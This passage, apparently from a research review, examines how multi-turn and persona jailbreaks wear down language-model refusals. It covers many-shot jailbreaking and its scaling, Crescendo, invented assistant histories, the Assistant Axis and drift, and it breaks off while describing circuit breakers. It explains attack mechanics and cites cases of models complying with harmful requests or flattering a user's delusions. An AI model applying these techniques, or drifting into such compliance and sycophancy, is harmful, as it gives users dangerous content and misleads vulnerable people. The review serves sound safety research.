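| Short reminder, fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after a change in score | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after a change in score | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instructions, after a change in score | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

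Without a reminder, the score fell by almost three-quarters in 14 replies, so recent models can lose an assigned character quickly. Some of that drop may come from the conversation rather than a fading persona, since a student who has already said they can't sit still has less reason to mention it again. Reminding the model when the persona showed signs of fading worked no better overall than reminding it on a schedule. The specific instructions worked best, but they used the same list of symptoms that the judges scored, so the model may partly have learned what was being scored.

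Reminders helped only briefly. With the short reminders at fixed points, the score fell by an average of 0.55 points between ratings when the model had just received one, and by 4.77 points when it hadn't. The intervals without reminders include the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast. Repeating the system prompt also helped in the 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues, especially in later turns. Fraile Navarro brought Paul back in all ten conversations where he restored the missing persona.

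An attacker can use reminders as easily as a developer can. The DAN prompts included instructions for when the model slipped out of character, and the attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues repeats the role in every message. Fading is therefore most likely to weaken a jailbreak when the user assigns a role once and never reminds the model of it. Leins and colleagues measured only how well the model played the student, so their results don't show whether a reminder that restores a character also makes the model more willing to answer unsafe requests.

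## Do the model's earlier answers act as precedent?

Suppose the restaurant's pirate chatbot has already given away the recipes for the bread and the salad dressing, and a customer now asks for the chowder recipe. The two earlier answers may make the chatbot more likely to give away this recipe too, or they may only be evidence that it was easy to persuade from the start.

Researchers also disagree about whether the model must have written the earlier answers itself. Someone with programming access could type the bread and dressing recipes into the history under the chatbot's name. These invented answers should have the same effect as real ones if precedent works through the text alone, but they may not if the model treats its own words differently.

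### Learning from examples

Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. After a few English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will translate the next word without further training. A conversation full of answered harmful questions also gives the model examples, so in-context learning could lead it to answer the next harmful question too.

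In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They used a model without safety training to answer harmful questions and presented the results as a long dialogue between a user and an assistant. They then added one more question and sent it all to the target model as a single query. Against Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256.

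People often describe this result as success rising along a power law. Strictly, the power law applies to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. After n examples, the average is

C × n^(−α) + K

where C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly examples take effect, and K is a floor. Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero. Every fourfold increase in examples then halves the quantity, and the chance of the harmful answer goes from 0.03% after one example to 2% after four, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256.

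Anil and colleagues found similar curves on harmless tasks such as trivia questions, which suggests that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. Safety training made a harmful answer less likely at the start, but each further example helped the attack as much as before. Larger Claude 2.0 models learned faster from the examples than smaller ones.

The examples could be on different subjects from the final question, as long as they were varied. When the final question was about deception, a mix of examples from all the other categories worked as well as examples about deception, but examples about discrimination alone didn't work. So if a model playing a pirate has answered many questions of one kind, those answers may set little precedent for questions of another kind.

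Later results on small models are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (2025), which tested ways to strengthen the attack on models of about that size, found that more examples didn't consistently raise the success rate. It suggests that small models may use long inputs poorly, or that developers may have trained them against attacks with a particular number of examples. Both findings can be true, because a given harmful answer can become more probable without the model complying more often.

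### Shifting the odds between characters

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation that fits persona jailbreaks more closely. They treat the earlier answers as evidence about which character is speaking. At first, the default Assistant is far more probable than, say, a ruthless schemer. Whenever the model gives an answer that the schemer would give but the Assistant wouldn't, the odds shift towards the schemer. They call the resulting probability the model's "belief" in the character, and estimate it from the model's outputs.

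The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). After N in-character answers, the logarithm of the odds is

log odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the starting value, which is negative for an unlikely character, and γ is the weight of the evidence. The exponent is below 1, so each further answer counts for less than the one before. To turn the log odds back into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

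The table uses invented values: b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Earlier in-character answers | Log odds | Chance that the next answer is in character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 36 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 64 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% |

The evidence builds up gradually, but the probability hardly changes at first and then climbs steeply. The two characters are equally likely when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

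N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

or 36 answers in this example.

To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 exchanges in which a user asked whether a statement was something the assistant would say. The yes-or-no answers fitted a psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic or nihilistic character. They also pushed the model towards or away from the character by changing its internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading), which should have the same effect as changing b. Pushing towards the character reduced the number of examples needed. The equation predicted the model's answers at push strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the crossover point was 0.97.

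If the equation also applies to persona jailbreaks, a description of the role should raise b. Raising it from −6 to −2 in the example would cut the crossover from 36 answers to four, so a strong opening prompt could replace much of the history. Similarly, when Anil's group combined their examples with a second attack that sets a model's instructions against its safety training, harmful replies increased at every length they tested. A study that stops after five turns might also miss a steep rise, finding no compounding in a conversation that would have reached the crossover at turn 20.

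The equation also implies that an out-of-character answer counts as evidence against the character. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this, because every answer in their histories fitted the character. *GRAF* (2025), which describes an automated multi-turn attack, gives examples in which safety warnings in a model's earlier answers made later refusals more likely.

Not every in-character answer is evidence that the model will comply with a harmful request. Nine sea stories are evidence that the model is playing a pirate, but not that the pirate would give out dangerous recipes. This may be why 102 turns of harmless role-play didn't lower refusals in the experiment by Luz de Araujo's group.

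The main test used a single 8-billion-parameter model and yes-or-no answers about personality. The researchers also chose characters they expected a model to learn within 128 examples, so that they could see the whole curve. Nobody has shown that the equation that predicts one-word agreement with a callous statement also predicts when a model will write the pages of instructions that a harmful request may call for.

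### Content or length

Both explanations assume that the content of the earlier answers matters. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the content sometimes makes little difference. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful questions that models refused when asked directly. Before each question, they placed up to 128,000 tokens of harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, one exchange repeated many times, ordinary prose or meaningless dummy text.

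Harmless exchanges worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Dummy text also matched or beat harmful exchanges on those models, and precedent can't explain its effect because it contains no answers to imitate. With 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges fitted into the same total length, success depended more on the length than on the number of exchanges.

However, most of these tests began with an instruction designed to weaken refusals. When the instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted until the input was close to its maximum length. The filler may therefore have strengthened an existing jailbreak without being enough to jailbreak a model by itself. That would also fit the results from Luz de Araujo's group, whose personas came without an instruction to weaken refusals.

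More text didn't always help the attack. With the jailbreak instruction in place, success peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens of examples, then fell, and rose again only near the maximum. A ten-turn chat might contain a few thousand tokens, so it would probably fall in the range where success was lower.

Kim and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B without post-training. Harmful examples worked better on it than harmless ones, as the precedent explanation predicts. Post-training made the model more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to harmless ones. Meta had reported training the model against many-shot jailbreaks, so it may have learned to recognise long lists of harmful exchanges. Kim and colleagues also took their harmful examples from public datasets, while Anil's group had generated new ones. A model might resist familiar examples and still follow a precedent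 set by unfamiliar ones.

In a real persona jailbreak, the earlier answers usually form a connected conversation, often about one subject, rather than a list of harmful exchanges or meaningless filler. Neither experiment therefore shows directly how much those answers act as precedent.

### After one successful jailbreak

*Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces MTJ-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often an attacker who gets one harmful answer can get another. The researchers used four automated attacks on 15 models, with 320 harmful requests for the first turn. In the second turn, they asked a new question without any attack.

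When the new question was an unrelated harmful request, models answered it 20% to 29% of the time on average, depending on the attack used in the first turn. When the new question followed up on the first answer, they gave a harmful reply 53% to 65% of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet, the only closed model, was more resistant and gave harmful replies to related questions 10% to 18% of the time.

The two averages aren't directly comparable. The researchers asked the related questions only if the first attack had succeeded, but asked the unrelated ones either way. Many of the related questions were also general, such as a request to hear more, and didn't mention anything harmful. As in the swearing example from Russinovich's group, the conversation history may have helped only by letting the user avoid stating the harmful request.

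The unrelated questions are therefore a better test of precedent. Yang and colleagues report how often those questions succeeded overall and how often they succeeded after a failed first attack. If the second figure is a share of the failed attacks, we can work out the rate after a successful one. When the attack added an optimised string of characters to the first request, the next question succeeded on Llama 3 8B about 7% of the time after a failure and 28% after a success. On Mistral 7B, the rates were about 12% and 54%.

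Easier requests probably don't explain this difference, because the researchers drew the second questions from a pool of unrelated requests. But the text of the first attack stays in the history, and if it defeated the model's safety training once, it may do so again whatever the model wrote in between. The failed conversations also contain a refusal or an unhelpful answer, which may make the second question less likely to succeed. To isolate the effect of precedent, an experiment would have to keep the attack text and replace only the model's first answer.

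Yang and colleagues also don't report how often models answered the same second questions in a new chat. Some of the models had little safety training and may have answered many of these questions anyway. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a 20% success rate is higher than, lower than or the same as the rate in a new chat.

On Llama 2 7B, the success rate rose from 3.75% at turn two to 78% at turn three and 80% at turn four, but much of this jump may come from selection. Yang and colleagues describe the later turns as what happens once the model has answered the second question. If so, the figures for those turns leave out most of the conversations in which it had refused.

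### The same harmful reply after different histories

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined a model's internal activations to find out why conversation history helps an attack, which success rates can't show. They studied Crescendo, the gradual attack that Russinovich's group had introduced the year before.

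They took the final harmful reply from a successful attack and measured the model's activations on it after only the final user message, then after the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. The reply was identical each time, so any change in the activations had to come from the earlier text.

To interpret the activations, the researchers trained a small classifier on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless pairs of requests and replies, each from a single turn. It labels each token of a reply as harmful or harmless from the activations at that token. On replies it hadn't seen, it was right more than 99% of the time. The researchers then measured what share of the fixed Crescendo reply the classifier labeled harmful.

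That share tended to fall as they added turns. The largest drop usually came from adding one turn before the last, which fits the finding by Wei's group that attacks often need only their last few messages. When the researchers replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the harmful content, the share rose sharply. They suggest that Crescendo keeps the model's activations in a region associated with harmless text, so the signals that normally lead to a refusal stay weak.

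Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. A Crescendo message often refers back to the previous answer, so without that answer both the message and the reply are out of context. Adding one turn makes the exchange coherent again, and this may change the activations even if the model isn't treating its earlier answer as a precedent.

In one of two further tests of the role of the model's own replies, the researchers put the whole history into a single user message, which removed the markers showing that the assistant had written part of it. The share of the final reply that registered as harmful was almost the same, and the attack generally still worked. So the model didn't seem to give its earlier answers extra weight because they were marked as its own.

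Next, they kept the conversation as it was but prevented the model from using its earlier replies when it processed the last one. In some cases, more of the last reply registered as harmful, so the earlier replies had been helping to make it look harmless. In others, hiding them made much less difference, and the user's messages seem to have accounted for most of the effect. If precedent from the model's own answers were the main reason Crescendo succeeds, hiding those answers should have had a large effect every time.

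This is unusually direct evidence of how conversation history changes the way a model processes a harmful reply, but it comes from only five conversations. All five were successful attacks that the researchers had carried out by hand on two versions of Llama 3 8B, the standard model and one with an added defence called circuit breakers, which is meant to interrupt harmful output. None of the tests compared attacks with and without a persona.

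The classifier was trained on single-turn exchanges, in which a harmful reply follows a harmful request. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may be detecting some other difference between those exchanges and a long conversation. They also didn't compare the Crescendo turns with unrelated small talk of the same length. Because the reply was fixed, the experiment measured how the model represented a harmful answer, not how likely it was to write one.

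### Whether the model has to have written the answers

Most of the evidence suggests that invented answers can set a precedent. The dialogues in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* were invented, and Weng's group jailbroke several models with histories that another model had written. Invented histories can also work on newer models. *ContextualJailbreak* selected 40 for their success against an open model, and these succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5 but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7.

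It may not even matter much whether the answers are labeled as the model's. Anil's group swapped the "user" and "assistant" labels in some of their dialogues, so that the harmful answers appeared to come from the user. This changed the starting probability of a harmful answer, but further examples raised it at about the same rate as with the original labels. If anything, the attack worked better with unusual labels, possibly because safety training hadn't covered them.

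Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice answers they didn't write. They first found trivial choices that a model made consistently, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters. Then they inserted an earlier answer in which the model appeared to choose the opposite, and asked for a final decision. Claude Opus 4.5 stuck with the inserted answer roughly two-thirds of the time. In 28% of cases, it went back to its usual preference without identifying the earlier answer as someone else's.

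So a single invented answer can often override a stable preference, at least when little is at stake. Whether models recognised an inserted answer was also largely separate from whether they resisted it. In other tests, models were more likely to say that an answer wasn't theirs when its writing style was unfamiliar, and more likely to abandon it when it conflicted with their usual preference. This suggests that resistance depends more on the earlier answer's content than on who wrote it.

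When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations in which the assistant's answers had been replaced, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement unprompted. In one example, the assistant boasted about committing fraud in the inserted replies. Opus 4.5 refused to continue and said that it wouldn't have said those things. An attacker who writes a villain's lines for the model could therefore provoke a refusal instead of setting a precedent. However, the researchers picked this example because it was striking, and the model might have refused because of the content alone.

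Some evidence suggests that models process their own writing differently from other models' writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions as the models read various replies. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and higher when many tokens seem possible. Five large chat models were all more certain when reading their own replies than another model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

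The effect also held when the researchers told all five models to act as pirates. Each was more certain when reading its own pirate talk than another model's. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 70B was more certain when it was playing the same character that had written the text, and most certain when that character was the default Assistant.

Greater certainty about the next word could make a model continue a role more firmly or refuse more firmly, so it isn't the same as greater willingness to comply. But the result is a reason for caution about experiments with invented histories, because a large model may respond somewhat differently to a conversation it really had. It also means that the single-message result from Bullwinkel's group, which comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, might not hold for much larger ones.

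Precedent therefore doesn't require a real conversation, although a real one has practical advantages for an attacker. Anil and colleagues note that apps such as ChatGPT and Claude don't let users insert false replies into the history. A user could paste an invented dialogue into one message, but would have to write the model's side. In a real conversation, the model supplies those answers itself, in its own style. Nobody has yet compared the effects of real and invented in-character answers on the same harmful request, so we don't know whether real ones set a stronger precedent, or by how much.

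## Does the model settle into a persona from one turn to the next?

A model could keep answering in character because earlier turns have strengthened the persona, or only because each new message prompts another in-character answer. If the restaurant's chatbot is settling into its pirate persona, the same message should get a more pirate-like reply after ten turns in the role than after one, and an ordinary question should become less likely to bring back the usual assistant. Testing this requires measuring how far each reply is from the model's default character. Lu and colleagues built such a measure from the activations of three open models.

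### A scale from the Assistant to other roles

Lu's group worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan. In each role, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model picked out the replies in which the model really played the part. The researchers averaged the activations over those replies to get one typical pattern for each role. They also averaged the activations over replies to the same questions in the model's normal character.

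The direction they call the Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations as the Assistant) − (average activations across the fully played roles)

To find a reply's position, they average the activations over all its tokens, which gives a long list of numbers h, and multiply each number by the matching number in v:

position = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

A high total means that the reply resembles the default Assistant, and a low one means that it resembles the other roles.

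Lu and colleagues had reason to expect one direction to capture much of the difference between roles. The pattern that best separated the roles was nearly the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant was close to the extreme on the evaluator and consultant side. In Qwen, the pirate was among the roles least like the Assistant.

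Position also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards the Assistant while it answered persona jailbreaks, it gave far fewer harmful replies, usually by turning to a harmless version of the question rather than refusing. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant slightly raised the rate of harmful replies.

Still, a single number leaves out most of what happens in a reply, since even the whole set of role patterns accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chats. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the one true Assistant direction. Its experiments suggest that models may separate the Assistant from a played role partly with the same mechanisms that separate the Assistant from a story. A low position could therefore mean that a reply reads like fiction, even if the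 model has not become more committed to a character.

### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues then had the three models hold long conversations with simulated users and recorded the position of every reply. For each model, they converted about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They used each message to try to predict the position of the next reply and how far it had moved from the previous reply's position.

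They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (variance of the thing predicted)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. It was between 0.53 and 0.77 for position, depending on the model, and 0.10 for the change since the previous reply.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position. On this reading, a chatbot playing a pirate sounds like a pirate when asked about his feud with the navy and like an assistant when asked how long to simmer clams, and ten turns in the role make little difference. If each message instead pushed the model further from its previous position, the message should have predicted the change in position well.

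But the low R² for change is less informative than it looks. If position depended only on the latest message, the change between two replies would depend on the messages before each of them, and the prediction used only one of those messages. Even with perfect predictions of position, R² for the change would be about 0.5 if consecutive messages were unrelated, and lower if they were similar, as they usually are in a conversation.

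The same pair of figures could also come from a model that does settle into a persona. Suppose, on an invented scale, replies about coding average 10 on every turn, while replies in therapy-like conversations fall steadily from 8 on the first turn to 2 on the seventh, entirely because of the accumulated history. There are equal numbers of each, and individual replies vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knew only the topic of the latest message could then predict a reply's position on the scale with an R² of 0.68 and its change from the previous turn with an R² of 0.11. Lu's messages came from four kinds of conversation, and a message's topic is usually obvious from its wording.

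The model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones through the user's messages. If the pirate mentions a feud, the customer may well ask about it next, and that question will draw out more pirate talk. The analysis attributes this talk to the question, although the customer asked it only because of the earlier answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on the conversation before it.

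A high R² when predicting from the latest message doesn't rule out an effect of earlier turns. Adding the previous reply's position as a predictor would help show whether that position carries over to the next reply. Sending the same message after different conversation histories would be a better test.

### From the first turn to the second

A separate experiment by Lu's group comes closer to a jailbreak. On the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions, which made 2,750 openings. The researchers followed each opening with the same 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and calculated the share of harmful replies.

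The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation (r) ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 across the models, so distance on the first turn accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies on the second (r²).

Much of the rest probably depends on which character the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Openings that stayed close to the Assistant very rarely led to harm. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that leaving the default character makes harmful traits possible but not certain.

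Every opening led to the same 440 questions, so harder questions can't explain the correlation. But the instruction to play the role was still in the history on the second turn. A prompt to play a demon may produce both a distant first reply and a harmful second one, without the first reply contributing to the second. To find out whether answering in character made the difference, the researchers would need to ask the same harmful questions directly after the role prompt. The correlation shows that a role's effect lasts into the next turn, but not that it grows.

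### How ordinary questions drew a persona back

One of Lu's case studies follows a persona jailbreak over a whole conversation. In the first message, the user told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's position fell far below the Assistant's usual range, and the model answered several requests for unethical information.

Qwen's position then fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which required Qwen to invent a life story, and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments. After enough explanations, its position was back in the Assistant's normal range. The user then asked for help getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied with the earlier unethical requests.

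This result is some evidence against the idea that in-character answers strengthen the persona. Qwen's history contained a jailbreak prompt and several harmful answers, which should have reinforced the persona, but a few mundane questions weakened the effect. The result also fits the finding by Luz de Araujo's group that personas fade faster when the user asks for help with ordinary tasks.

This is only one conversation, though, and Qwen had not answered the passport question earlier. A broker of financial secrets may be less willing to help with forged documents at any point. A fair comparison would also ask the passport question straight after the jailbreak. In the other half of the reruns, Qwen still complied after returning to the Assistant's range, so the return evidently didn't cancel the persona, whose description was still in the first message.

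In their study of long coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found a quicker way to bring back the intended assistant manner. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the next question largely restored it, and moved all 23 models they tested in that direction. Models that had hardly drifted also scored near the maximum afterwards, so the exchange seems to prompt an assistant-like manner in general rather than repair drift specifically. Compressing the earlier conversation did not reliably reset the drift.

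If 78 tokens can override the effect of a long session, that effect can't have been very strong. But Ding and colleagues measured how models present themselves and how they write, and a model can return to its usual tone while still complying with requests it would normally refuse.

### Drift without an attacker

In the conversations that Lu's group used for its prediction results, models also moved gradually away from the Assistant persona, even though nobody was trying to jailbreak them. The group ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion about AI. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, with a short biography and a topic. The model under test had no system prompt or assigned role.

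In coding and writing, positions fell slightly but stayed within the Assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they ended much lower. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

A model that responds almost entirely to the latest message could still drift gradually over a conversation. Models moved furthest from the Assistant persona when users disclosed something painful, asked for a particular author's voice, demanded descriptions of the model's inner experience or pressed it to reflect on its own workings. People usually work up to such messages, so the replies would drift even if earlier turns had no effect on the model. Models stayed close to the Assistant persona when users requested a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation, and such requests make up most of a coding conversation.

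The simulated users may have exaggerated the drift. A model playing a distressed person for 15 turns has to write something new each turn, and making the disclosures more intense is an easy way to do that. People read all the transcripts to check that they seemed natural, but Lu and colleagues think the users probably weren't fully realistic. The averages for late turns also include only the conversations that lasted that long, which may have been the more absorbing ones.

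In one case of drift, a simulated user discussed AI consciousness with Qwen and kept rejecting its cautious answers. As the user pushed, Qwen's position fell and its answers became less cautious. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality, and it later praised the user as a pioneer. Qwen's position stayed low for the rest of the conversation, but the user never went back to ordinary requests, so the pressure that had lowered it continued.

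The researchers replayed the same user messages while keeping Qwen's activations from falling below a set level on the axis, and its answers stayed measured. The messages were therefore not enough by themselves to cause harm, and did so partly by shifting the activations along the axis. The replay doesn't show whether the earlier replies made the later ones worse, because the intervention changed every reply.

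Some of the 23 models that Ding's group tested drifted substantially during coding sessions too, and neither a model's developer nor its reasoning ability predicted which ones. Length could explain the difference from Lu's results, since Ding's sessions were long agent tasks and Lu's coding chats ended by turn 15. The measures could also explain it. Ding's group mostly found drift in how models presented themselves, and Lu's measure, a position averaged over the whole reply, might miss that when the reply is full of technical explanation.

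OpenAI has noticed the problem in real conversations. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

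This frank statement, from a company with access to an enormous number of real conversations, supports the view that length can weaken refusals. But OpenAI gives no rates and doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of what people write in long conversations. Someone in a crisis who has been writing for hours is likely to send different messages from someone who has just started. Also, even if a model's chance of error is small and the same on every turn, it is more likely to make at least one error in a longer conversation.

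OpenAI has since changed its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, by OpenAI's measure. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time. Missing that kind of risk is a different problem from drifting, because a model could stay in character as the Assistant and still miss a danger that is visible only across several messages.

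### Whether drift continues or levels off

Even if a model does carry something over from turn to turn, its drift may stop. Suppose that each message moves the model 10 units away from the Assistant, and that a fixed share c of its previous distance carries over:

distance now = c × (previous distance) + 10

If c is below 1, the distance levels off at 10 / (1 − c). It grows without limit only if the model keeps all of its previous distance.

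| Share carried over | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Final level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 18 | 24.4 | 33.6 | 44.6 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | None |

With a share of 0.5, nearly all the change happens by turn five, so a persona could deepen over the first few turns and then barely change over the next fifty. With a share of 0.8, a five-turn study would show a steady climb, which researchers might wrongly expect to continue.

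Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted an equation of this form to simulated conversations. They measured how far a model's next-word predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities. In one task, Llama models had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three formal bullet points while the user pressed them to be more conversational and add personal anecdotes. In another, models played airline and retail customers with set goals and temperaments.

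In neither task did the divergence keep growing. Dongre and colleagues related each turn-to-turn change to the current level D:

change = a + b × D

They read a negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards a stable level, −a/b. In the terms of the previous equation, the share carried over is 1 + b. These are the results for the rewriting task:

| Model | b | Share carried over | Estimated stable level |
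| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

For the 70B model, divergence on one turn barely predicted divergence on the next. After a turn with a divergence of 10, the predicted value for the next turn was 15.0, and after a turn with a divergence of 20, it was 14.5. We would expect this pattern if each turn's divergence varied randomly around a constant level, independently of the turn before. This resembles Lu's conclusion that the latest message matters most.

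The fit is shaky, however, because eight turns contain only seven changes, and series that short tend to give a negative b even when the quantity drifts randomly with no level to return to. The share in the last row of the table is beyond −1, which implies swings that grow every turn rather than a stable level. The reminders may have caused those swings by pushing the divergence down on the turns where they appeared. The reminders also didn't lower the estimated level for the 70B model, although Dongre and colleagues describe the reduction as consistent. In the customer task, reminders cut the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

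The model's behaviour could also have changed while its divergence from GPT-4.1 stayed constant, because GPT-4.1 was reading the same lengthening conversation and could have changed in the same way. The customer task avoids part of this problem because a judge model also rated how well each reply suited the assigned customer and goal. Those ratings held steady or improved slightly over the conversation. However, the customers had mild characters, and no one was trying to get them to say anything harmful.

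A model's behaviour can also level off in an unusual state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and tracked the meaning and style of the replies. When both debaters were copies of the same model, conversations started out similar across models, then diverged towards a meaning and style typical of each model. Repeated runs ended in similar places. The pattern also appeared when the models discussed the topics neutrally instead of taking sides, so the assigned roles weren't the cause.

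One score that Ko and Geiping offer as evidence is weaker than they suggest. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread within one model's replies, and they treat any result above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the distance already includes the spread of both groups, so the result is above 1 for any two groups that vary, even if they have the same centre. Two completely overlapping groups of equal spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. The plotted paths and repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are distinct, but they don't show that the models had stopped moving at turn 20, when the debates ended.

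When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each also tended to move towards the other's region, though some moved more than others. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This suggests that in a persona jailbreak, a user who keeps up the role-play could keep a model in character for a long time, even if the model would drop the persona once the subject changed.

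Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 Anthropic report on conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. In about 90% or more of them, the two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. A stable end point can evidently be far from a normal assistant's manner. No user enters these conversations with an ordinary request, the kind of message that brought Lu's insider-trading broker back.

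### The same question in a new chat

In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to edit a model's weights so that it could no longer easily adopt an unwanted persona, such as a flatterer or a deliberately harmful adviser. To check whether a longer conversation would bring the persona back, they wrote five-turn scripts and kept the persona's instructions in the system prompt throughout. They also wrote a version of each fifth question that would make sense by itself, so that the question could be asked both at the end of the conversation and in a new chat.

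The paper gives scores for the five-turn conversations but none for the fresh chats, so it doesn't measure the effect of history. In those conversations, a judge model rated how strongly each reply expressed the persona, from 0 for no sign of it to 4 for complete dominance. Converted to that scale, the edited Llama 3.1 8B's average for flattery rose from 0.02 on the first turn to 0.20 on the fifth. Its average for a persona that invents facts was 0.38 on the first turn, 0.54 on the second and third, and 0.32 on the fifth. The other three personas stayed at or below 0.08.

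None of these personas came back strongly, but the edited model hardly ever answered in character, so the conversation contained few in-character answers that could have reinforced them. The result is therefore weak evidence about an unedited model that adopts the role on turn one.

Another test revived the persona in the same edited model far more than five turns of conversation did. In this test, an attacker had five attempts at each question and reworded the text around it after reading the earlier replies. The strongest of the five replies averaged 0.98 for flattery and 1.18 for invention, well above anything in the five-turn conversations. The comparison favours the attacker, because it was trying to revive the persona and only its best result counted, while the scripted users just continued the discussion.

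## Do single-prompt defences hold over a conversation?

Testing a single-prompt defence on longer conversations can help show whether multi-turn attacks differ in kind from single-turn ones. Suppose the restaurant retrains its chatbot until one-message tricks get the chowder recipe only 4% of the time. If a longer conversation is just a series of such tricks, a customer who tries ten of them should now succeed about 34% of the time. The retraining should also have cut the success rate per message about as much for patient customers as for those who try only once. If patient customers still succeed almost as often as before, their conversations probably contain something that the retraining didn't cover.

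### Circuit breakers against Crescendo

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content. During training, the model and a frozen copy of the original read the same harmful requests and replies. The training compares their activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and applies a penalty:

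penalty = max(0, cosine similarity of the new and original activations)

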